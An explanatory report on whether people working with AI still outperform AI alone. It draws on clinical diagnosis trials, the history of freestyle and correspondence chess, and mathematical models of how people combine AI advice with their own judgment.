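# Will a person working with AI remain better than AI alone at creative and analytic work?

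## What is being compared

Human-AI collaboration is work that a person and an AI system do jointly. For example, a doctor reads a scan alongside an AI's suggested diagnosis, or a copywriter asks a language model (an AI system that writes text in response to instructions) for ten slogans and reworks one. Researchers often call such a pair a centaur, a term from chess, where teams of a human and a computer were for a time the strongest players. As AI systems improve, it becomes less clear how long the human will remain useful, and the answer depends a good deal on what the pair is compared with.

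This report distinguishes three ways of doing a task. An unaided person does it without AI. An assisted person does it with AI help and has the final say over the result. AI alone takes it from instructions to finished result, with no human correction in between.

People constantly run two questions about these performers together. Does AI improve a person's work? To find out, compare assisted people with unaided ones. Does a person improve AI's work? That takes a comparison of assisted people with AI alone, and it can come out the other way. Here are some invented scores, out of 100:

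| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 70 | 70 |
| Assisted person | 78 | 78 |
| AI alone | 85 | 60 |

On both tasks, the person scores eight points higher with the AI's help than without it. On task A, though, the pair scores seven points lower than the AI alone, so anyone who cared only about the score would leave the person out. On task B, the pair scores higher than either the person or the AI alone. A researcher who filled in only the top two rows would see no difference between the tasks, and recruiting more participants wouldn't help, because the tasks differ only in how the AI scores alone, which the researcher didn't measure.

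The remaining comparison is between an unaided person and AI alone, which is what AI benchmarks usually measure. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that this is a different question from how well people and AI perform together. They outline a study that would measure programmers alone, AI alone and the two together.

Real results can resemble the invented column for task A. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They averaged 75% with traditional resources. With an AI system that set its own assessment beside theirs and commented on the differences, they averaged 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if it went second. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that they held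 the AI back. It also does not show that they added to the AI's accuracy, and a reader who saw only the 75% and 85% scores would not realise this.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial that shows this more clearly. In 2024, researchers gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model and left the rest with conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The researchers also ran the model by itself, and it scored 16 points above the physicians who had no access to it. Comparing only the two groups of physicians would have suggested that the model was of little use to doctors, when in fact it could have helped them a lot and they mostly failed to benefit from it.

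In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and combine the peer-reviewed experiments on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI. In those 54, people with AI scored 0.35 lower on the same measure than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

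The shortfall is somewhat uncertain. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 54 experiments may differ systematically from the others, and the results of those 54 vary enormously. Comparing the pair with the better of two noisy averages also slightly biases the test against the pair, because noise tends to inflate whichever average comes out higher. But the same team found the same pattern in 2024, in an almost entirely separate set of studies that mostly used older kinds of AI.

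### The basic terms

Augmentation means that the assisted person does better than the unaided person. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either the unaided person or AI alone. (Some researchers call this synergy.) Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors. If L is the error that each performer makes on a set of cases, complementarity holds when

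L(together) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }

This standard is purely relative. A poor doctor and a poor program can meet it by making fewer mistakes together than alone, while nobody can meet it when working with an AI that makes no mistakes. It can also be checked only once the right answers are known, so it gives a doctor no direct guidance on the case at hand.

A person and an AI working together can do better than either would separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order, both starting from the recommendation of a conventional ordering formula. Averaged over three test scenarios, people who also saw the model's proposal scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two working without the other.

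However, the choice of tasks can predetermine such a result. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports pass rates on programming problems of 0.67% for AI alone, 18.89% for unaided programmers and 31.11% for programmers with AI. The researchers deliberately chose problems on which the human contribution would show, admitting a type of problem only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its instances and each of several leading models at most 10%. The figures are good evidence that AI helps programmers with such problems, but they don't measure how much of programming is like that.

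Another way to use a person and an AI is pooling, in which a fixed rule, such as averaging, combines answers that each gave without first seeing the other's. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and language models in a similar way in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. Pooling can produce complementarity without either the person or the AI correcting the other, so its successes are weak evidence about whether people can spot an AI's mistakes.

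The crossover is the point at which AI alone becomes better than the assisted person at a given task. In the invented table, task A is past it and task B is not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes an equivalent in its mathematical model, the level of AI capability above which it is better to bypass the person.

### Human, combined and AI periods

Jan Kulveit, who also led the evaluation paper above, and Rose Hadshar put these comparisons in chronological order. Their post *Cyborg Periods* (2023), from the Prague research group ACS, divides a field's history into up to three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may start to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, and adding a person makes little difference or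 worsens the results.

Their examples date from early 2023. They put high-level organisational decisions in the human period, programming, trading and visual art in the combined period, and chess, go and shogi in the AI period. They thought global supply chains had been in a combined period for decades. Under their scheme, a combined period might be very short, a field might jump from the human period straight to the AI period, and some fields might never reach the AI period.

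The combined period is complementarity on the scale of a whole field. The scheme is a bit imprecise at that scale because a field contains many tasks, and a programmer may be past the crossover on one and far from it on another. Kulveit and Hadshar allow for this, noting that one could apply the same stages to sub-fields or particular abilities. A statement like "programming is in its combined period" is therefore an average over many tasks, and that average can stay the same while many of them pass the crossover.

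### Why not just accept the AI's answer?

A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* argued that a human with a chess engine cannot be worse than the same engine alone, because the human can always play the move it suggests. The same argument applies to any task, since a person can hand in the AI's work unchanged and so should score at least as well as the AI. If so, the AI period, in the strict sense of AI alone beating a person working with AI, can never arrive.

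A person using the best available policy will do at least as well as the AI alone, because they could simply accept every answer. But someone who always accepts adds nothing. To do better than the AI, the person has to reject some of its answers, and they then risk doing worse. On yes-or-no questions, the assisted person's accuracy minus the AI's equals the share of cases in which the person rejected a wrong answer minus the share in which they rejected a right one.

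It is hard to tell good rejections from bad ones. Another comment under the post gives the example of an AI whose advice is better than the human's in 99.9% of cases. If, over a thousand cases, the person always caught the one where the AI was wrong but also wrongly saw an error in 1% of the others, they would make one good correction and about ten bad ones.

Real figures are less extreme but often follow the same pattern. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven studies in which medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's and then settled on a final answer. In one, radiologists read knee scans with the help of a simulated AI. They kept their own reading 440 times when the AI disagreed, and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, one point higher than that of their first readings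 and three points lower than the AI's. In three more of the studies, the AI was also the most accurate, followed by the assisted doctors and then the unaided doctors. In the other three, the assisted doctors beat both baselines, so correcting the AI can improve results. The gain was clearest on spinal X-rays, where assisted doctors reached 88%, compared with 79% unaided and 78% for the AI.

Overrides can also improve results when some people make them but not when others do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A court that gives every judge the same discretion gets mostly bad overrides, but one that could identify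 the better judges beforehand might let only them overrule the algorithm.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed rule for combining a person's judgment with an AI's cannot, in general, guarantee even the accuracy of the less accurate party. They assume that both parties give calibrated probabilities, meaning that when one of them says 70%, the thing happens 70% of the time, and that the rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or no. Essentially the only rules that never do worse than the less accurate party are those that always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. A more collaborative rule needs further knowledge to guarantee this, such as a record of how the two parties' errors are correlated.

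The argument's second weakness is that it treats the person as free. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* suggests redefining the periods by how one would best spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it goes to people. In the combined period, it is split between people and AI, and neither share would drop to zero even if its price changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it goes to AI, and moving a dollar to people makes the result worse. On this view, a person working with an AI can outscore the same AI alone and still be the wrong purchase. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $60 and adds two points, while $60 of extra computing adds three, the buyer should choose the computing.

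The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* sets out a notation from Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. Performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The unaided person's performance is f(0, L), AI's alone is f(K, 0) and the pair's is f(K, L). Haupt and Brynjolfsson want evaluators to report how much one more minute and one more unit of computing each add to performance. A buyer can then divide each gain by its price to compare spending on human time with spending on computing.

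Few published comparisons hold spending equal, and the difference often makes people look better relative to AI. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr and colleagues at the AI evaluation group METR note that a human would need a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, for each task on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The AI agents spend a few dollars at most. The researchers expect recent systems to do much better on a comparable budget, so an AI-alone score bought for a few dollars is best treated as a low estimate. They don't know at what point extra computing stops helping, and they expect it to help more on large projects that can be split into parts than on some other work.

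### What "alone" leaves out

In these experiments, "AI alone" means that nobody intervenes between the prompt and the answer, although people still set the task. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, four language models diagnosed 40 cases without a physician's help. One investigator gave every model every case, with a prompt to answer as an orthopaedic surgeon and give one main diagnosis and five alternatives. Other people had chosen the cases and knew the right answers.

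Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on the longest tasks that people complete successfully with its systems. Kulveit and colleagues observe that this data implicitly measures a person and an AI working together, since the user picks tasks that suit the AI, corrects its output and does some of the work themselves. Choosing among finished outputs raises a similar problem. If an editor picks the best of ten AI drafts and prints it unchanged, the result still depends on the editor's taste, and the fair comparison for AI alone is a draft that the AI picked.

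A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* says that people would still supply preferences and feedback even in the AI period, but leaves open whether it should then count as a combined period. Under this report's definition of AI alone, stating what one wants is part of the instructions, but sending a draft back with corrections counts as help with the task.

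## Chess: how long human and computer teams stayed ahead

Chess has the longest record of people and computers competing both separately and as teams, so people often look to it for clues about how long such teams will stay ahead of AI alone in other work. The computer runs an engine, a program that searches possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but chooses the moves himself. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. The Independent reported that it ended level, with two wins each and two draws, and Kasparov won a play-off without computers. A year later, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. Anand's skill with the software may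 have helped, since The Independent's reporter had never seen anyone else operate it nearly as fast. Neither match could show whether the person added anything to the engine, because no engine played alone.

### The freestyle tournaments

That comparison became possible in 2005, with the first of eight large online "freestyle" tournaments. Entrants could use any combination of people and machines, including a machine by itself. Machines did badly in the first event. Two versions of Hydra, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

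Within days, two American amateurs using three computers beat teams of grandmasters and won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) lists Steven Cramton's rating as 1685 and Zackary Stephen's as 1398. Both are ordinary club ratings, many hundreds of points below a grandmaster's.

In 2010, Kasparov concluded from freestyle chess that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, quote him in support of human-computer teams in other fields. The amateurs' win is weak evidence for such a general claim. It was one event, and people credited the winners with the better process after they had won, which makes it hard to judge the process separately from the result. Shoresh and Loewenstein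 (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, cite research that gives some further support to the part about weak humans. It compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between them. Chess skill evidently did not separate the better centaurs from the worse ones, though some knowledge of the game may still have been necessary.

### What the human did

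Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed freestyle tournaments, described the human's work in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). Before the game, the person prepared openings that led to positions where long-term plans mattered, or that suited a known weakness of the opposing engine. During the game, the person ran several engines on the position, compared their suggestions, and decided which moves deserved more time. If a line looked critical, the person could play its first few moves on the analysis board and run the engine from there, so that it searched further along that line. When engines scored several moves as equal, the person chose one using knowledge of which pawn structures and endings tend to be favourable.

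A game from 2014 shows how this could help and how it could fail. Erdogan Günes had to choose between a rook move that led to a drawn ending and a queen check that later analysis showed would have won. Several engines scored the check as roughly a draw, because it relied on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Günes trusted them and drew. His opponent was running a different engine, Komodo, and saw the strength of the check on his own screen while Günes was deciding. In tests on a four-core computer, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three minutes. When testers entered the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

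Here the person saved Stockfish two and a half minutes, which mattered because Günes had spent only three and a half on the move. Faster computers and better search made this kind of help less useful. By 2014, Nickel was finding that standard computers played without error many endings that earlier machines could not handle in the time available. Players can also now look up the exact result of any position with up to seven pieces in databases called tablebases, so nobody needs to judge those positions.

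Comparing engines helps only when they are similar in strength but have different weaknesses. Nickel noted that this advantage faded between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka dominated the other engines, and returned when Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo became close rivals. The advantage could therefore be lost whenever one engine got far enough ahead.

Human knowledge of openings and long-term structure stayed useful for longer. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes an earlier game in which the engines of the time favoured castling. That kept an extra pawn but led to an ending that the defender could hold. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate. But Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, thinks that engines with neural networks, which learn how to evaluate positions, have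 ended most such opportunities. When he checked his old games with them, he found serious errors in almost all of them. Human taste in openings can now be a handicap. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, warns that playing his beloved Kan Sicilian, a defence for Black, risks a loss in correspondence chess.

The drawbacks of involving a person did not shrink in the same way. Nickel lists problems such as slips in operating the software, misread analysis and time lost handling it, while an engine playing alone kept calculating throughout its opponent's turn. Ozymandia, who took part in the same event, adds in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* that missed games and mistakes that changed results affected the final standings.

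### When the lead ended

The first signs that a computer alone could compete with these teams came in June 2007, when a 32-processor machine playing by itself finished first among 112 participants in a qualifying event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

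Results depend on opponents and luck, so it helps to look at the moves as well. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to assess 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. Freestyle entrants accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But overall, freestyle entrants' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Some of the computers had more time to calculate, which makes that comparison a little unfair to the human and computer teams. Even so, the teams' lead in these years looks smaller than the list of tournament winners suggests.

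By 2014, the centaurs' lead was smaller still. After 18 of the 29 rounds of that year's Freestyle Battle, they had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 games against engines alone, a score of about 56%. But they had played White, which has a slight advantage because it moves first, in 54 of those 96 games. Giving the two colours equal weight lowers the score to about 54%, and chance could plausibly produce a lead that small over 96 games. Against Cryptic, a private engine on powerful hardware, the centaurs scored exactly 50% over 30 games. In the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

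Tournaments that tested centaurs against engines show a centaur lead from 2005 to 2008, a small and doubtful one in 2014 and none in 2017. On that evidence, the lead lasted at least three years and at most about twelve. People often say it lasted 15 to 20 years, which means counting from 1997 or 1998 to between about 2013 and 2017. The end date is reasonable, but the start date marks Kasparov's defeat and his first advanced match, neither of which tested a centaur against an engine. The lead may well have begun before anyone tested it, since even an engine weaker than a grandmaster can catch a grandmaster's blunders, so 15 to 20 years is a possible estimate but not a measured result.

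### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is a good place to check whether people still add anything to an engine's play, because players have days to consider a move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Draws have become steadily more common in ICCF world championship finals. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and those for the 33rd come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

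| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

The last two rows overstate how decisive the finals were. In the 32nd, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four other games were decisive. Edwards took the title with two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. In the 33rd, all ten wins resulted from the death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The other 126 games were draws, and ten people shared the title. The 34th final was 54% complete in August 2026, and Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded that every finished game had been a draw.

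Sceptics think the players have become operators of chess engines. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a post on a computer chess forum, Jouni (2023) described the event as 17 versions of Stockfish playing one another. Another member expected a win only if somebody miscopied the engine's move, though he doubted that every move was Stockfish's first choice, since there are many ways to draw.

On the other side, Fischer argued in *A 30 month tournament*, after the 28th championship, that certain players kept succeeding and that this proved they were doing more than copying. This was a fair point at the time. Dronov won the 22nd, 27th and 29th titles, which would be very unlikely if the players were interchangeable, although better hardware could explain some of his success. But a final with ten champions can't provide this kind of evidence.

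Edwards thinks the main remaining hope may be to manoeuvre for a long time within a fixed pawn structure, following a plan too long for an engine to calculate. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final and took 37 moves to induce one pawn advance he wanted. He believed he could force the next, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

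The draws do not prove that people contribute nothing. Nobody has yet solved chess mathematically, as *The future of chess* points out, but these results suggest that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a player can win only when the opponent makes a losing mistake. When such mistakes are very rare, playing better than the opponent rarely earns extra points. Suppose an engine alone would lose one game in 100, and a person working with it would turn half of those losses into draws, saving one game in 200. A finalist in a 17-player event plays 16 games, so this help would change one result about once in every dozen finals.

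Organisers are trying to make the results more informative. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn, and describes a test of a scoring system that gives more credit for a draw with extra material than for an equal one. Another ICCF event, which players discussed in the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Jouni, 2025), starts games from unbalanced openings. Engine championships already do this to produce more decisive games, as The Spectator explains. Unbalanced openings would make a human contribution easier to see, but measuring it would also require entering engines alone, with the same openings and thinking time.

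### Can a weaker partner help a stronger one?

Shoresh and Loewenstein modeled a human-computer team using only chess programs. Maia, a network trained on human games to play like a strong club player, took the place of the human. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. If both chose the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a third component, the manager, picked one of the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

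In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The average scores per game were:

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong engine as manager, at its best | 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on this pair | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

Knowing the partners helped a manager more than being much better at chess. The strong engine was a surprisingly poor manager. At its deepest search setting, it would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves, but making it stronger hardly improved its choices between Maia's moves and Leela's. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the engine judging each move as if a player of its own strength would continue the game, when Maia and Leela had to. The trained manager saw only the position, not the suggested moves, and had learned from the results of earlier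 games which partner to trust there.

The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with three increasingly strong versions of Leela. The strong engine and the trained manager each still produced a team that beat Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but not at the two larger gaps. The oracle still made large gains by taking Maia's move in a few important positions.

So a weaker partner can help a stronger one, but the occasions become rarer and harder to recognise as the gap grows. The oracle's results are probably too high an estimate of the help available, because it played out both moves against the actual opponent before choosing. It could therefore profit from a move that was no better in general but happened to work in that game. The experiment also leaves out much of what freestyle players did, because its managers could not direct a search or investigate a disagreement.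 No people took part, so it cannot show how well a human would recognise when the weaker partner could help.

### How far chess resembles other work

Like doctors and editors who work with AI, a chess player with an engine must decide when to overrule a system that is usually right. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to have the same experience as correspondence players within a decade, while Saghafian and Idan see a future for human and computer teams in many fields. Chess differs from most of that work in ways that favour the computer.

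The rules of chess are fixed and simple to program, so an engine can practise against itself without limit, as Leela did. Every game also ends in an undisputed result, which makes it easy to tell whether a change has improved the engine. An advertising campaign or a legal strategy offers far less practice, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded even after it is over.

The players also have no relevant information that the engine lacks, because the whole position is on the board. A person can improve on the engine only by analysing that position better. A doctor, by contrast, may have noticed something about the patient that isn't in the notes, and could use it to correct an AI that reasons from the notes better than the doctor does.

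## When a person improves on AI: the conditions

To improve on an AI, a person must either have information that the AI lacks or tend to make mistakes on different cases. The person must also use this advantage without spoiling answers that the AI had right. The radiologists who read knee scans in the study described earlier met the first condition but not the second, because they rejected many of the AI's wrong answers but even more of its right ones.

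*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how valuable separate information can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and an AI has the same rates. Because so few people have the disease, most flags are false alarms, and a flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease. But if both flag the same patient, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance is 83%.

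Now suppose the AI analyses the same scan in the same way as the doctor, so it flags exactly the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flag as an independent opinion will put the chance at 83%. This mistake is called correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. In WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers behind the framework, compares the result to an echo chamber.

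### A model of shared evidence

Bennouna, Saurabh Amin, Daniel Huttenlocher, Asuman Ozdaglar and two others, mostly at MIT, model the evidence about a quantity, such as the price a house will fetch, as a large stock of separate clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues. The overlap, v, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. If the AI has 100 clues and the person has 45 of them, v is 0.45.

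The model measures the quality of an estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Twice as many clues give twice the precision. Let p be the precision of the guess that anyone could make beforehand (from average local prices, say), h the precision of the person's own evidence and a that of the AI's, and let T = p + h + a. The expected squared errors, or losses, are then:

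Unaided person: 1/(p + h)

AI alone: 1/(p + a)

Assisted person who neglects correlation: 1/T + 2va/T²

The assisted person in the last line averages the prior guess, their own estimate and the AI's, weighting each by its precision. If the three errors were independent, the loss would be 1/T. But an unusual clue that the person and the AI share pushes both estimates off in the same direction. The covariance of their errors is v/h, and the two estimates have weights h/T and a/T, so the shared clues add 2 × (h/T) × (a/T) × (v/h) = 2va/T² to the loss.

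Here are the losses when p = h = 1 and v = 0.45. The last column is for a perfect combiner, a person who knows exactly how the two estimates are related and weights them accordingly.

| AI's precision | Unaided person | AI alone | Assisted person | Perfect combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.418 | 0.403 |
| 1.55 | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.373 |
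| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |

At a precision of 1.2, the AI is already better than the unaided person, and the assisted person is better than both. The AI alone overtakes the assisted person at about 1.55. At 2, the AI alone is better, though the person still does much better with AI than without it.

This happens because a person who neglects correlation gives their own estimate too much weight, and the excess grows as the AI becomes more precise. When the AI's precision is 1.2, the perfect combiner gives their own estimate a weight of about 25%, and the person who neglects correlation gives it 31%. When the precision is 2, the right weight falls to about 6%, because the AI has most of the person's clues as well as many others, but the person who neglects correlation still gives their own estimate 25%.

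More overlap brings the crossover forward. In general, AI alone is better than the assisted person once its precision exceeds

[h − 2vp + √((h − 2vp)² + 8vh(p + h))] / 4v

With p = h = 1, this threshold falls from 1.55 at an overlap of 0.45 to about 1.10 at an overlap of 0.67. When the overlap v is above one half, the AI's help also makes the person worse if its precision is below (p + h)(2v − 1), which is 0.68 at an overlap of 0.67. At that overlap, an AI with a precision of 0.3 would raise the person's loss from 0.500 to 0.511, even though its estimates contain some new information. The two thresholds meet at an overlap of 0.75. Above that, the person or the AI, whichever is more precise, does better alone than the assisted person.

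### Does AI alone always win in the end?

The researchers conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. In their model, this is true at any overlap above zero. A person who perfectly combined the AI's estimates with their own judgment would never do worse than the AI alone, so the researchers attribute the AI's eventual advantage entirely to people misusing its estimates.

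This is correct, but it makes better use of AI sound more valuable than it is at that stage. In the last row of the table, learning to combine the estimates perfectly would cut the assisted person's loss from 0.363 to 0.331, but the AI's loss is already 0.333 without the person. Nearly all of the training's benefit would come from catching up with the AI, and an organisation could get that benefit by using the AI alone.

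The conclusion also depends on the model's assumption that AI improves by drawing more clues at random from a fixed pool, so the overlap stays the same while the AI's precision rises. If developers trained an AI specifically to find what experts miss, as the researchers recommend, the overlap would fall and the crossover would move further away. The model also assumes that the person knows how reliable the AI is, and that the AI can keep finding clues until it reaches the crossover.

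The last assumption may well be false. The researchers distinguish clues that the AI can reach, such as records and test results, from clues that it can't, such as some of what a doctor observes at the bedside. The AI's precision can never exceed that of all the reachable clues together. Suppose this limit is 1.4 in the example above. Once the AI has used every clue it can reach, its loss is 0.417 and the assisted person's is 0.403. The person stays ahead for as long as the limit stays at 1.4, even without learning to allow for overlap. But a new sensor, or a hospital rule that doctors write down more of what they see, could end the lead by raising the limit past 1.55.

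Rearranging the formulas shows that AI alone beats the neglectful person only when T(2va − h) is greater than 2vah, where va is the precision of the evidence the person and the AI share. This is impossible when va is half of h or less. So if at least half of the person's evidence stays permanently out of the AI's reach, AI alone never overtakes the assisted person, however much else it learns. In the example with an overlap of 0.45, AI alone overtook the assisted person when it had about 70% of the person's evidence.

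But a permanent lead can be tiny. If an AI has half of the person's evidence and is ten times as precise as the person, its loss is 0.0909 and the assisted person's is 0.0903. Few buyers would pay for the person's time to get that improvement.

### How much weight people give to AI

There is some evidence that professionals neglect the correlation between an AI's predictions and their own information. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the summary of a study in which radiologists made this mistake and also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

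Counting shared evidence twice does less damage if the person also discounts the AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier model by the same six researchers to include both mistakes. The task is a yes-or-no question, and the person multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor, t, before adding it to their own. If the person ignores the overlap between the two sets of evidence, a weak AI can do harm only when that overlap is above 1 − t/2. Halving trust from full (t = 1) to t = 0.5 therefore raises this limit from 0.5 to 0.75.

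The drawback of low trust is that AI alone overtakes the assisted person at a lower relative capability. At an overlap of 0.5, if the person trusts the AI fully, AI alone does better once it is 1.62 times as capable as the person. If trust is 0.5, that threshold falls to 1.41. If trust, t, is below 0.5, AI alone does better even with no overlap once it is 1/(1 − 2t) times as capable as the person. So AI alone can overtake an assisted person even without correlation neglect, if the person gives good advice too little weight.

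Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and then saw the response of one of two language models. The analysis covers 315 workers, who got 61% right alone and 82% with AI. Those with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two, scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Those with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

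Double counting was not the main problem. Estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the data ruled out complete neglect of it. Estimated trust, however, was just 0.285. Workers accepted GPT-4o's answer about 70% of the time when it differed from their first answer. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%, better than the real workers but slightly below GPT-4o alone.

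The same kind of rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real workers when the AI was Llama. The rule used only two numbers, while the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. Their judgment contributed something the rule lacked, and it evidently helped more with the AI that made more mistakes.

The low overlap may be specific to this setting. The workers were not experts, and their estimated overlap with the AI ranged from about 0.20 in mathematics to nearly zero in moral reasoning. A radiologist and an AI examining the same scan may overlap much more.

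### Winning the right disagreements

On yes-or-no questions, an AI that is more accurate than a person is right in most of their disagreements, so the person can't improve on it by overruling it at random. They have to recognise when the AI is wrong, and someone who does this well enough to improve on one AI can still make a more accurate AI's results worse.

Suppose a person gets 80% of questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, the person keeps their own answer 75% of the time when it is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is 90% accurate, the person corrects it on 6% of all questions and replaces its right answer with a wrong one on 4.5%, a net gain of 1.5 points. If the AI is 98% accurate, those figures become 1.2% and 4.9%, a net loss of 3.7 points. The person judges disagreements equally well in both cases, but the more accurate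 AI makes fewer errors for them to correct and gives slightly more right answers that they could wrongly replace.

Campagner and colleagues turn this into exact conditions. Assume that the final answer never changes when the person and the AI agree. Then the assisted person beats both the unaided person and AI alone if, and only if, two things are true:

- When the person sticks to their own answer against the AI's, the AI is wrong more often than right.
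- When the person switches to the AI's answer, their own first answer was wrong more often than right.

If the AI is more accurate than the unaided person, the first condition is enough, because anyone who beats the AI also beats the unaided person. If the unaided person is more accurate, the second condition is enough.

People sometimes change an answer after the AI has agreed with it. In the study of spinal X-rays, doctors changed 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones in this way, a net loss of six correct answers. But when they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, they were right 45 times and wrong nine times, a net gain of 36 over the AI. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general condition that covers such cases. For people to improve on the AI, their net gain from disagreements must exceed their net loss from changing agreed answers.

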